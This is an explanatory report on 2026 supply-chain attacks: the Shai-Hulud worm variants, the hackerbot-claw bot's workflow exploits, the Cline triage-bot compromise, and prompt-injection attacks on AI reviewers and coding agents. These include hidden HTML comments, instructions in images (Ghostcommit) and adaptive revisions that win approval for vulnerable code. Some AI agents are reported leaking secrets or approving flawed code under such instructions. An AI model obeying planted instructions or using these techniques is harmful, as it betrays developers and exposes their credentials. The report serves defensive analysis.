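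In April 2026 a version named Mini Shai-Hulud appeared in four packages for SAP's business software, listed in The Hacker News' *SAP-Related npm Packages Compromised* (2026). By 30 April it had infected intercom-client on npm and the machine-learning package Lightning on PyPI, according to Wiz's *Supply Chain Campaign Targets SAP npm Packages with Credential-Stealing Malware* (2026). The worm could now spread from JavaScript developers to Python developers. The number of GitHub repositories with stolen credentials rose from about 1,200 after the SAP wave to 1,800 by 30 April, according to a count cited in SANS Internet Storm Center's *TeamPCP Weekly Analysis* (2026).

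A larger wave began on 11 May with the packages of TanStack, a collection of web-development tools. The attackers hijacked TanStack's release workflow without stealing an npm token. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* reports that a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility. The worm also began adding itself to settings files for Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, and VS Code, a code editor. These files can run commands when a session starts or a project opens, so the worm could restart even after the user uninstalled the infected package. Unlike the Nx malware, it did not need the AI assistant to follow a written request.

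On 12 May TeamPCP published the worm's source code on GitHub. GitHub removed it, but Datadog found that others had already copied it. SC World's *TeamPCP releases 'vibe coded' Shai-Hulud source code, issues challenge* reported that the group offered $1,000 for the biggest supply-chain attack and, in a note with the code, described it as "vibe coded", meaning that an AI system had written much of it at the group's request. The note is stronger evidence of AI authorship than the emojis in the September script, though criminals' statements about their own work are not very reliable.

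The first clones appeared within days. TechNadu's *First Shai-Hulud Worm Clones Emerge in NPM Supply Chain* describes four malicious packages that together had just over 2,600 weekly downloads, so the clones reached few people at first. But investigators could no longer assume that an attack using this code came from TeamPCP. *Mini Shai-Hulud worm turns public, NCC Group warns* (Salivio, 2026) reports that by 18 June the security company NCC Group had counted more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages in the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign, with about 404 malicious versions.

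### ChainDrop and later variants

On 4 August 2026 attackers compromised the maintainer of keyv, a small data-storage library with over 600 million downloads a month. They used a worm that Elastic's *Shai-Hulud strikes again* calls ChainDrop. Microsoft analysed the same malware and classed it as a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud.

ChainDrop looked for npm tokens that could publish packages without a second login step. Microsoft found that the worm could also abuse some projects' trusted publishing, which would give the infected releases valid provenance attestations. Many malicious versions had no matching change in the public source code, so a maintainer who watched only the repository would have missed them. With a suitable GitHub token, the worm could add its settings files to up to 50 branches (parallel versions) of each repository. Opening the project could then infect a developer's computer,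 even if the developer didn't install any package.

Version 12 of npm, released the month before, blocks the install script that ChainDrop relied on, but not the route through editor settings. Developers who had not updated npm lacked this protection against the script.

Elastic and Microsoft each reported more than 400 infected packages. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave a much higher count from Aikido on 5 August, but on 16 August Antipov (2026) reported 444 in *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm*. The higher count may refer to package versions, as in the September 2025 reports, but this is a guess.

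Download totals also differ. Elastic counted 1.3 billion a month for packages linked to the keyv maintainer, while *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) covers the wider campaign. These figures measure the packages' normal popularity. Only people who downloaded an infected version during the hours it was available were at risk.

Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that Aikido found a known Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases in September, after a gap of 111 days. Variants then appeared in Tensorlake's npm package on 8 October and in a package for the Ruby programming language in November. Trent (2026) argues in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that such attacks went from novel to ordinary during 2026.

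### Triggers that punish responders

Responders normally revoke stolen credentials as soon as they can, as CISA advised in September 2025. This was sound advice for a worm that only stole secrets and spread, but several later variants could delete the contents of the user's home directory when stolen credentials were revoked.

| Variant | What triggers the deletion |
|---|---|
| First worm, September 2025 | No known trigger |
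| Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025 | The worm finds no working GitHub token, including other victims' tokens, and no npm token |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | GitHub rejects a stolen token that the worm checks every 60 seconds |
| ChainDrop, August 2026 | Someone revokes a GitHub token that the worm is monitoring; the worm installs this monitor only under some conditions |
| Tensorlake variant, October 2026 | Someone revokes a stolen GitHub token |
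| Ruby variant, November 2026 | Someone revokes a stolen GitHub token |

The details of the last two come from Cross (2026), *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, and Pandya (2026), *Shai-Hulud Descendant Surfaces in Malicious Ruby Gem That Steals Credentials*.

GitLab (2025), another code host, called the November trigger a "dead man's switch". It warned that thousands of machines might lose their files at once if GitHub deleted the worm's repositories or npm revoked stolen tokens in bulk. GitLab said the worm monitored its access continuously, but the code GitLab published checks only once. If that code is complete, a mass takedown would mainly have endangered machines on which the worm was just starting. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also points out that Datadog's analysis does not show that every infection ran the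 deletion code.

The May version did keep checking. The security company Penligent notes that the details come mainly from outside analysts, not from TanStack. Akamai examined the published source code but could not be certain that it matched the malware used against TanStack. Still, several companies described the same behaviour, so responders have good reason to assume the trigger is real.

ChainDrop also put a stolen GitHub token in a public commit message, next to a warning that blocking the token would crash customers' live servers. Elastic treats the warning as an attempt to scare people out of revoking tokens.

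Responders should isolate the infected machine and stop the worm on it before revoking the GitHub token. SANS Internet Storm Center recommended this sequence in August 2026. *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, by the software company Infinum, describes a similar plan for responding to Mini Shai-Hulud. Infinum's staff would disconnect a machine, copy its disk as evidence, confirm that no trigger was active, and then replace the secrets. They found no infected machines, so they never had to test the plan. Elastic advises victims to revoke their tokens but does not mention isolating the machine first, an omission that could be harmful if the monitor is running.

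Disconnecting an infected machine from the network could cause the November version to delete files. This could happen if the machine has no npm token and loses access to GitHub before the worm has made its check. Switching the machine off avoids this but loses any evidence in memory. Responders can then copy the disk using another computer, since starting the infected system might restart the worm.

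Waiting to revoke the stolen tokens is also risky, because the attacker can keep using them. The registry can reduce this risk by removing infected releases and blocking new uploads, neither of which requires revoking a GitHub token. Data loss matters less if the infected machine is a temporary build server, as many are, since it holds little of value. The danger is greatest for a developer's own computer with no recent backup.

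An outsider who finds a GitHub token that a worm has posted, and has it revoked to protect its owner, might accidentally trigger the deletion of the owner's files. The finder has no easy way of knowing whether the infected machine is still running.

Once the machine is isolated and the worm has stopped, responders should use a clean computer to replace every secret the worm could have reached. They also have to check project settings for Claude Code and VS Code on every branch. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026), which draws on the work of the incident-response company Sygnia, reports that some victims had installed their own infected releases internally, so a rebuilt machine could fetch the worm again. Sygnia advises these companies to delete the bad packages and rebuild their release systems from trusted sources.

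## hackerbot-claw: a bot that attacked projects' build servers

On 27 February 2026, a week-old GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began opening pull requests that made other projects' build servers run its commands. The attacker did not have to win a maintainer's trust first, as Jia Tan had, or trick anyone into installing an infected package. The account's profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5", a language model made by Anthropic, and asked for donations in cryptocurrency.

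*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) is an early detailed account written for StepSecurity, which sells monitoring for build servers. According to its profile, the agent scanned public projects for 47 patterns of weakness, checked what it found and then attacked. Most of the attacks tried to download and run the same script from the attacker's website. The request for donations apparently failed. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026), an analysis for the company Pillar Security, found that neither cryptocurrency wallet had received a payment.

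Most of the campaign took place over about 37 hours. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* dates the campaign's start to 05:12 UTC on 27 February and its end to the evening of 28 February. Sharma reports one more attack, on 2 March.

### An outsider's code and an outsider's text

The attacker relied on two old flaws. One is a privileged workflow that fetches an outsider's code and runs it. Akri, a project for connecting small devices to server clusters, had a workflow that raised the version number when someone commented `/version minor` on a pull request. The workflow fetched the pull request's code and ran its `version.sh` script without checking who had commented. The attacker added one line to the script, opened a pull request and posted the comment. Akri's build server ran the altered script, and the job failed only later, when it tried to save its changes.

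The other flaw is template injection, in which a workflow pastes an outsider's text, such as a branch name, into a command line. GitHub inserts the text before passing the line to the shell, the program that runs commands, so nothing in the line marks which part came from the outsider.

In Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent project, the attacker's pull request changed one character in a settings file, and its branch name contained a hidden command. A comment started a formatting workflow, which tried to write the branch name to a file. According to Sharma, this step should have taken milliseconds but took 2 minutes and 38 seconds, so the command probably ran.

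Maintainers can prevent this by putting the outsider's text in an environment variable, a named value that the shell can use without running it as part of the command. Robinson recommends this in the Open Source Security Foundation's advisory, and also recommends checking that whoever starts a workflow is a trusted collaborator. In InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects*, the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly compares the flaw to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a website runs as a command on its database.

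Security companies had already warned about vulnerable workflows. In September 2025, Orca Security reported that it had exploited them across thousands of repositories, including some belonging to Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA.

### Six attempts on awesome-go

awesome-go is a popular list of software written in the Go programming language. Its maintainers ran a quality check on every incoming pull request, using a small Go program stored in the project. The workflow had the project's permissions, but it fetched the contributor's copy of the project and ran the contributor's copy of the checking program. Its token could push changes and merge pull requests.

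Go runs any function named `init` before the main part of a program. The attacker added an `init` function to the checking program so that their commands would run before the check began.

The first four pull requests arrived within half an hour, early on 28 February, and none of them worked. Sharma blames the failures on errors in fetching the code, while Cohen thinks the pull requests were quick probes to see which workflows responded. The attacker then turned to other projects and came back that evening.

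The fifth attempt succeeded. The quality check took 5 minutes and 37 seconds, far longer than usual, and afterwards the project's bot posted its standard failure message, so the attacker could see that the code had run. The sixth pull request came eleven minutes later and also sent the workflow's token to the attacker's server. The six attempts took 18 hours.

The attacker could have used the token to edit the list, for example by adding links to malicious packages. The token was due to expire after about an hour, and Cohen could not determine whether anyone used it before then. A token without write access would have prevented such edits, though the attacker could still have run code on the build server.

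### The first Trivy breach

Trivy, made by Aqua Security, scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many companies run it automatically in their builds. One of the Trivy project's workflows compared the program's interface before and after a proposed change, and that workflow ran with the project's permissions.

Cohen explains that Trivy's workflow could execute code from a pull request, despite a comment in the workflow file that this never happened. The workflow fetched the pull request's version of Trivy's repository, then ran a step that installed Go using a component stored in that repository. An attacker could therefore change what the step did by editing the component in a pull request.

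The workflow also had access to a personal access token for aqua-bot, an account that Aqua used for automated jobs. This token was more powerful than awesome-go's short-lived one. In *20 Days Later*, Proulx (2026) counted at least 33 workflows that used the token and inferred from its name that it worked across all of Aqua's open-source projects. BoostSecurity, where Proulx works, had detected the flaw in Trivy's workflows on 29 November 2025, three months before the attack.

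In Sharma's account, hackerbot-claw's pull request started the workflow at 03:28 UTC on 28 February. Nineteen minutes later, someone used the stolen token to push a change directly to Trivy's main code. The change defaced the project's front page with a joking message claiming that its author had found a leaked token and revoked it.

But someone had been using the token since the day before. *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, on Stéphane Robert's blog, reproduces a timeline that a Trivy maintainer compiled from GitHub's audit logs. The table combines that timeline with times from BoostSecurity and Sharma.

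| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February, 00:18 | An account called MegaGame10418 opens a pull request to attack the workflow |
| 27 February, 00:27 | The web address that collects its stolen data receives its last request |
| 27 February, 12:01 | Someone starts using aqua-bot's token without permission |
| 28 February, 03:28 | hackerbot-claw's code runs in the workflow |
| 28 February, 03:47 | Someone uses the token to deface Trivy's front page |
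| 1 March, 00:14 | A script starts deleting Trivy's releases |
| 1 March, 00:27 | Someone renames the repository and puts an empty one in its place |

BoostSecurity recovered the program that MegaGame10418 used, which searched the build server's memory for secrets and sent them to an outside address. BoostSecurity thinks the attacker most likely got the token this way. The first unauthorized use of the token came more than 15 hours before hackerbot-claw's workflow run. hackerbot-claw may have stolen the same token again, or its operator may already have had it. So the 19 minutes between the workflow run and the defacement don't measure how long the theft took.

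Trivy's maintainers believe one attacker probably controlled both accounts. According to Stéphane Robert's blog, they based this on matching country codes, software identifiers and token fingerprints. The match is suggestive, but two people who shared a stolen token could leave similar traces.

The attacker deleted all of Trivy's GitHub releases from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1, so builds that downloaded Trivy from GitHub stopped working. Cohen counts 97 deleted releases, while InfoQ and *When Your Friend's House Burns Down Twice* (Hirschberg, 2026) give 178. None of the three explains the difference. Aqua restored the repository on 1 March and published a new release. The maintainers found no changes to the source code, but outsiders can no longer check the deleted files for tampering.

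It is unclear which credential the attacker used for the deletions. Proulx infers from a series of failed automatic jobs that Aqua replaced aqua-bot's token at about 06:08 on 28 February. If so, the old token should not have worked eighteen hours later, when the deletions began. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the company replaced credentials on 1 March, which would fit the use of the old token. Aqua also says it missed some credentials, which allowed a second breach in March.

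### The editor extension

The attacker also published two malicious versions, 1.8.12 and 1.8.13, of Trivy's extension for the VS Code editor on Open VSX, a public store for editor extensions. Versions up to 1.8.11 were safe, according to *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages. *CVE-2026-28353* (2026), an entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, classifies the problem as embedded malicious code.

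When a developer opened a project, the extension silently started up to five AI coding assistants with their permission checks turned off. Version 1.8.12 gave them about 2,000 words of instructions that presented the theft of passwords and keys as a legal investigation. Version 1.8.13 used a simpler method, telling the assistants to save what they found in a new GitHub repository under the developer's account. This would look like ordinary GitHub use on a network monitor.

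This attack was new mainly in its delivery through an editor extension and its legal cover story. The malicious Nx packages had prompted AI assistants to search for secrets six months earlier, although Cohen calls this attack the first in the supply chain, to Pillar's knowledge, to use AI coding agents to steal data.

The extension was available for about 34 hours. Cohen found no public repositories with the name that version 1.8.13 was supposed to use, and no confirmed victims. This does not rule out theft by version 1.8.12, which told the assistants to send the data through any channel they could find.

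Version 1.8.12 appeared on 27 February, the day before hackerbot-claw's pull request, which is further evidence that the breach did not start with that pull request.

### How Datadog contained the attack

The monitoring company Datadog had a similar flaw in one of its public projects, datadog-iac-scanner. A workflow there copied changed documentation files and inserted their names into a shell command. The attacker created a file whose name contained a hidden command. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper give the company's own timeline in *When an AI agent came knocking*.

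| Time on 27 February (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:26:25 | The attacker opens the first pull request |
| 05:26:42 | The hidden command starts on the build server but fails |
| 05:26:58 | Datadog's security staff receive an alert |
| 05:44:30 | The attacker opens a second pull request |
| 05:44:45 | The corrected command runs |
| 05:46:45 | The attacker pushes a harmless change to a new branch |
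| 16:28:00 | Datadog merges a fix |

The alert came from BewAIre, a system that uses language models to look for malicious code in the nearly 10,000 pull requests Datadog receives each week. It arrived 33 seconds after the pull request opened, too late to stop the command, which the workflow had started automatically 16 seconds earlier. The attacker corrected the command and tried again almost eighteen minutes after the alert, and this second attempt succeeded before people had understood the flaw.

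Limits that Datadog had set in advance protected it. The workflow's token could write to the project, so the attacker began with roughly the same access as at awesome-go. But Datadog required a pull request for every change to a project's main branch, and it prevented workflows from creating or approving pull requests. It also restricted who could create or move version tags. The attacker could add a new branch, but could not change the main code or publish a release. Hamsen and colleagues found no critical secrets that the workflow could access.

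At Trivy, the stolen aqua-bot token let the attacker push directly to the main code and work in other projects too. The attacker had run code on both companies' build servers, so the damage differed mainly because the available credentials had different permissions.

The fix took eleven hours from the first alert, according to Datadog's own record, which is a better source than Sharma (nine hours) or Cohen (more than twelve and a half). Sharma says the fix allowed only members and owners to start the workflow, passed filenames through environment variables and gave eight workflow files read-only access to the code.

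The attacker also tried prompt injection on an AI system that sorts Datadog's bug reports and on the ambient-code project's AI code reviewer, but both attempts failed.

### How many attacks succeeded

The published counts vary because the investigators looked at different periods and disagreed about what counted as a success. Cohen's report lists six targets and 14 pull requests, with confirmed code execution in three projects: Trivy, awesome-go and Akri. The report was published too early to include Datadog's own findings, and it leaves out the attack on RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust. BoostSecurity lists eight repositories. Hamsen and colleagues, who used GitHub's log of the account's activity, count 16 pull requests, two bug reports and eight comments across nine repositories.

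Sharma counts seven targets but gives the number of successes as at least four in one place, five in another and at least six in a third. InfoQ reports five.

Datadog's confirmation raises Cohen's count of confirmed cases from three to four. Microsoft is a probable fifth because of the long delay in its workflow. RustPython is a partial case, because its build server began to run a command hidden in a branch name, but the command failed when the server could not decode it. Including the probable and partial cases brings the total to six. These counts don't show how often such a bot succeeds, because nobody knows how many projects it scanned and passed over.

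The harm also varied widely among the projects where the attacker ran code. Investigators confirmed serious damage only at Trivy. At awesome-go the attacker stole a token that may never have been used, and at Datadog the attacker left a harmless branch.

### Was the attacker autonomous?

Several reports on the attacks accept the profile's description. Hirschberg, who helps maintain another open-source security tool, says the attacker "wasn't a human with a keyboard". Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* calls the bot "a fully autonomous exploitation engine", but Upwind also suspects that a penetration tester (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) was behind it. BoostSecurity says the attacker used OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, but gives no evidence.

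The profile is weak evidence because its author could write anything there, and claiming to be an AI agent attracts attention and makes it harder to identify the person responsible. The model's name is also unconfirmed.

The attacker's speed shows that the attack was automated, but not that an AI system made the decisions. Cohen found that the attacker copied one project and pushed the first change to it only 11 seconds later. A person could hardly type that fast, but an ordinary script could if the attacker had prepared the change beforehand. The Shai-Hulud worms also acted within seconds, and they followed fixed instructions.

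The attacker adapted the attacks to each project, which is better evidence that a language model was involved. At RustPython, the vulnerable step ran only if an automatic formatter found something to correct. The first pull request gave the formatter nothing to correct. Within nine minutes, the attacker opened a second one that added an unnecessary blank line, which the formatter corrected. An AI agent might well read the log of a failed run and try again in this way. A skilled person could also do this in nine minutes, especially with a language model's help.

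Cohen tested the claim of autonomy most carefully but reached inconsistent conclusions. Cohen writes in the summary that the agent very likely operated autonomously, but later concludes that a human operator used a language model to carry out the attacks. Cohen argues that a person chose the targets and strategy, while the AI wrote the malicious code and opened the pull requests.

Some of the evidence for a human operator comes from the workflow that updated the account's profile. Someone manually started 10 of its 69 runs, in four separate sessions. The activity was mostly between 02:00 and 06:00 or 17:00 and 19:00 UTC, which might suit a person in the Americas. Soon after the Trivy attack, the profile began updating every five hours instead of every 30 minutes, perhaps to attract less attention.

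An AI agent with access to the account could have done all of this too. The hours are not reliable evidence either, since Datadog recorded an attack at about 07:42 UTC, outside both periods. An agent that checked its own results could also have made the eleven-minute change of plan at awesome-go, which Cohen also sees as a sign of human judgement.

The choice of targets suggests that a person at least set the priorities. Dangerous triggers are common, as Nesbitt's count showed, so a bot that attacked whatever it found would probably have hit many obscure projects. Nearly all of hackerbot-claw's known targets were prominent projects or belonged to well-known organizations. A person could have picked them individually or told an agent to look for famous names.

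There are also signs that preparation began before the hackerbot-claw account was created. Cohen traced a related web domain to 31 January, three weeks earlier. BoostSecurity found that MegaGame10418 attacked a test project belonging to the software company New Relic on 27 January. If the same person ran both accounts, they had been practising the method for a month.

The evidence is consistent with a person planning the campaign and using AI tools for much of the work. An agent may have handled some attacks from start to finish, including the corrections after failed attempts. Investigators would need the operator's instructions and the model's logs to establish how much the agent decided, and neither was available for any of these accounts.

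## The Cline compromise and other attacks on AI reviewers and triage bots

Many open-source projects now use AI systems for the first review of what strangers submit. A triage bot reads each new issue (a bug report or request on GitHub), labels it, looks for duplicates and sometimes replies. An AI reviewer comments on pull requests and may approve them. This saves maintainers time and has spread quickly. Hamsen and colleagues counted more than 10,000 public workflows that ran Claude through Anthropic's GitHub component. CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, had over 200,000 installations by March 2026, according to *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026).

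AI reviewers and triage bots have to read text from strangers, and they need some of the project's permissions to act on it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) explains that a language model receives its instructions and the text it is working on in a single stream, with no reliable way to tell them apart. Anyone who can open an issue can therefore try to instruct a program that may have access to a token, a shell or the project's secrets.

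### From an issue title to the publishing tokens

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant with about 5 million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that ran Claude Opus 4.5 on every new issue. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands on the build server. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan describes how he found the flaw later that month.

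The workflow pasted the issue's title into Claude's instructions. Khan tried a title that looked like an error report and contained an instruction to install a helper tool before continuing. The tool's address appeared to belong to Cline's repository but could lead to code in an outsider's fork. Claude installed the tool in every test, and the tool's install script ran immediately, before Claude could inspect it. Khan ran these tests on a copy of the repository and paid for Claude himself.

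An attacker who got this far could steal very little directly. The workflow's token only allowed reading the code and editing issues, and the one exposed secret was the API key for Claude. But the attacker could also write to the project's cache, where workflows keep downloaded packages to save time. Workflows that run on a project's main branch share this cache, even if their authors never set up caching. Cline's nightly release workflow, which published a test version at about 02:00 UTC, loaded packages from this cache.

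Nobody can overwrite an entry in GitHub's cache, and the triage bot's token could not delete one. But since November 2025, GitHub had removed the least recently used entries as soon as a project's cache exceeded 10 gigabytes. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the real packages, then store malicious ones under the same names. The next nightly build would load them and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens.

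Those tokens could also publish regular releases. The two stores that carry Cline's editor extension, the VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, issue tokens to a publisher, and Cline used one publisher for both its nightly and regular extensions. On npm, the nightly and regular versions of Cline's command-line tool belonged to the same package.

### Unanswered reports and the wrong token

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried again on 8 January, wrote to Cline's chief executive on 18 January and sent a last email on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

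Someone had probably attacked Cline by then. Several of its nightly builds had failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February. Khan recognised the failure because Cacheract, a tool he had written to demonstrate cache attacks, can cause it. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed him and claimed to have working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline. He passed this on, and the next day Cline told him it had revoked all the old publishing tokens.

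Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that staff deleted the wrong npm token, then checked npm's page for managing the organization's tokens, which listed no active tokens even though the exposed one still worked. At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. About eight hours later, Cline published a clean version, marked 2.3.0 as deprecated and revoked the right token. StepSecurity estimated that there were roughly 4,000 downloads, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

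The attacker had added a single install script, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate piece of agent software. Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline calls the payload benign and the effect on users low, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish a script that stole passwords. Cline's editor extension, which has far more users, was not affected because staff had replaced its tokens correctly.

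Neither account proves that the attacker got in through the triage bot. Khan calls the bot the most obvious path, and Cline describes how an attacker could have used it, but neither identifies a malicious issue. The attacker is unknown and may have been a person using Khan's public tool. The only AI system known to be involved was the one Cline had installed.

Cline has since removed its AI triage workflows and stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It now publishes on npm only through trusted publishing. Its staff now test whether revoked credentials have stopped working, which would have exposed the mistake in February. Khan recommended going further by publishing nightly versions under separate names with separate tokens, so that an attacker who compromised the nightly build could not publish a regular release.

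### Claude's refusals at datadog-agent and ambient-code

Ten days after the unauthorised Cline release, hackerbot-claw tried prompt injection on the triage bot of datadog-agent, Datadog's main public project. It opened two issues about 14 minutes apart. The first told Claude to put the attacker's label on every open issue, and the second told it to add an invented team to the file that lists who is responsible for reviewing code.

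The attacker had apparently studied the workflow, because they referred to some of its defensive instructions in the first issue and told Claude to ignore them. Claude identified both issues as attempted manipulation and continued with its normal task. Hamsen and colleagues found that even a successful attack would not have reached sensitive secrets or let the attacker add code.

The next day the account attacked the AI reviewer of ambient-code/platform with a pull request that replaced CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude Code loads when it starts. The reviewer ran in a privileged pull-request workflow that fetched the attacker's version of the project, so Claude received the new CLAUDE.md as if the maintainers had written it. In that file, the attacker instructed Claude to alter the project's front page and post a false approval.

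Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to follow the instructions and put a warning at the top of its review. It also identified the instructions in a second pull request, where they were disguised as ordinary review guidelines. According to Sharma, the second review took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

The ambient-code maintainers had also limited Claude's tools. It could read pull requests, list issues and post comments, but it could not edit files or commit changes. If Claude had followed the attacker's instructions, these limits would have protected the front page but would not have stopped the false approval, because Claude's job required posting comments.

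Cline and ambient-code had both used a setting that let any GitHub user start the AI system, so the setting does not explain the different outcomes. The models and the attackers' texts both differed. Khan wrote a title requesting a plausible step in fixing an error, whereas hackerbot-claw posted issues openly telling Claude to disregard its instructions. The disguised guidelines at ambient-code were a harder test than those issues, but they were a single test.

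### Instructions that people do not see

Text in an issue can be invisible to maintainers. GitHub does not display HTML comments, which are notes in the underlying text, but an AI system usually receives them. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for hidden text addressed to AI systems. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million items.

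More than half of the attacks targeted maintainers' own bots. One in five named the bot's tools or output fields, so the attacker must have read the workflow first. In July 2026, for example, someone filed a normal-looking bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. In a hidden comment, they told the project's duplicate-finding bot to copy the workflow's token to a place where a later step might reveal it.

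Nakibly and Babo then replayed the 43 attacks on five models outside GitHub. One small, fast model carried out 19 per cent of them, and no model carried out any once the researchers removed the HTML comments. Projects can easily add this defence, but it works only on text hidden in HTML comments. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes testers who instead hid instructions inside an empty link. The count of 43 also leaves out visible attacks, such as hackerbot-claw's issues, so the total number of injection attempts is higher.

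About two-thirds of the 2,281 hidden texts in the study were harmless notes that projects' own agents had left for each other. But in ten projects, 47 of these notes recorded approvals or skipped checks, which creates another weakness because anyone who can comment can write one in the same format.

Attackers can also put the instructions in an image. In July 2026 Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga, of the University of Missouri-Kansas City, published an attack called Ghostcommit. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes two stages. In the first, an outsider's pull request adds an image and an AGENTS.md file that sets out coding conventions for AI agents and refers them to the image. Human reviewers seldom open images, and the AI reviewers Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit skip them by default, so the maintainers may merge the change.

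In the second stage, a developer asks a coding agent to write something routine. The agent reads AGENTS.md, opens the picture and finds instructions to copy the project's `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords and keys. It writes the contents into the new code as a list of numbers. Tools that scan code for secrets do not turn the numbers back into text, so they find nothing. Once the developer publishes the code, the attacker can decode the list.

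Chattopadhyay and Ediga tested the attack on three coding tools. Cursor and Antigravity leaked the secrets with several models, while Claude Code refused with every model they tried. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) points out that Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets in Cursor and Antigravity but refused in Claude Code. The program around the model, which decides what files to load and what rules to add, must therefore have caused the different results. Malwarebytes and NSFOCUS do not give the number of trials, so their reports do not show how often the attack works.

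The result also does not show that Claude Code resists injection in general. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack that spreads instructions through a library's source code. The attack made Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex act against users who had asked them to check whether the library was safe.

The Ghostcommit researchers also examined 6,480 pull requests in 300 very active public repositories. Of the merged ones, 73 per cent had received no substantive review from a person or a bot. Many were presumably the maintainers' own changes, so a stranger's pull request is probably less likely to be merged without review than this figure suggests. Still, requiring a maintainer to approve any change to the files that instruct AI agents would help against both Ghostcommit and the attack on ambient-code. Claude recommended this for CLAUDE.md in its review at ambient-code.

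### Getting an AI reviewer to approve bad code

Instead of giving an AI reviewer orders, an attacker can add comments that falsely describe bad code as safe, but such comments had little measurable effect in one test. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) used 100 short programs, each containing one known vulnerability. Some versions carried comments claiming, for instance, that a security team had already approved the code. Across eight models and 9,366 evaluations, the comments changed detection rates by between −5 and +4 per cent, and none of the effects was statistically significant. Without any comments, the commercial models found 89 to 96 per cent of the vulnerabilities, and the open-source models found 53 to 72 per cent.

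Thornton wrote the programs for the test, and real projects are larger and messier. The comments were also fixed in advance, so the test did not cover an attacker who changes them after a rejection. Cloudflare, however, tested comments on 100 malicious or abusive scripts and found that they can fool AI reviewers, according to *Cloudflare finds AI code review can be fooled*. The two results may be compatible. A reviewer can check for a vulnerability in the code itself, but whether a script is malicious may depend on its purpose, which a comment can misrepresent.

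Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, studied an attacker who can try again after a rejection. They wrote pull requests that reintroduced 159 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from 132 repositories, and gave an attacking agent up to five reviews to win approval. An attempt counted as a success only if the reviewer approved the code and a working exploit confirmed that it was still vulnerable.

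| What the attacker could change | Success against Sonnet 5 | Success against GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| A comment in the code, revised after each rejection | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| The pull request's description, in five prepared versions | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| The pull request's title and description, revised after each rejection | 8.2% | 1.3% |
| The code, revised after each rejection | 20.8% | 15.7% |
| The code, the description and replies to the reviewer | 44.0% | Not tested |

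The low figures for comments fit Thornton's findings. The attacker did much better by fixing exactly what the reviewer complained about and leaving another way in. In one case the reviewer rejected a file server because outsiders could request files from neighbouring folders. The attacker added the check the reviewer wanted, and the reviewer tested it and approved the change. But the server still followed symbolic links (files that point to other locations), so an outsider could use one to reach private files.

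The reviewer's explanations helped the attacker. When the attacker learned only that the reviewer had rejected the code, the success rate against Sonnet 5 fell from 20.8 to 11.9 per cent. Withholding explanations would also hinder honest contributors, who need to know what to fix.

Gong and colleagues then tested defences on the 33 attacks that had beaten Sonnet 5. The reviewer stopped 23 of them when told to check whether a revision removed the root cause of the problem. Using a newer model, Fable 5.1, with the original instructions stopped 18. Reviewing the 33 cases cost $12 originally, $52 with the root-cause check and $96 with Fable 5.1. None of the defences led the reviewer to reject the genuine fixes for the same vulnerabilities. A reviewer that could run a ready-made exploit stopped 29, but maintainers rarely have an exploit for a flaw they do not know about.

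These experiments gave the attacker some advantages. The attacking agent had a working exploit from the start, so it could check that each revision kept the vulnerability. No human took part in the reviews, whereas in many projects a maintainer still decides whether to merge. That safeguard may be weakening, as Pipeline Mag's *AI Code Reviewers Can Coach Attackers to Approval* (2026), an AI-generated article, reports that GitHub now lets approval from its own AI reviewer, Copilot, count towards a project's merge requirements. Gong and colleagues did not test Copilot.

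### Why a low success rate is not enough

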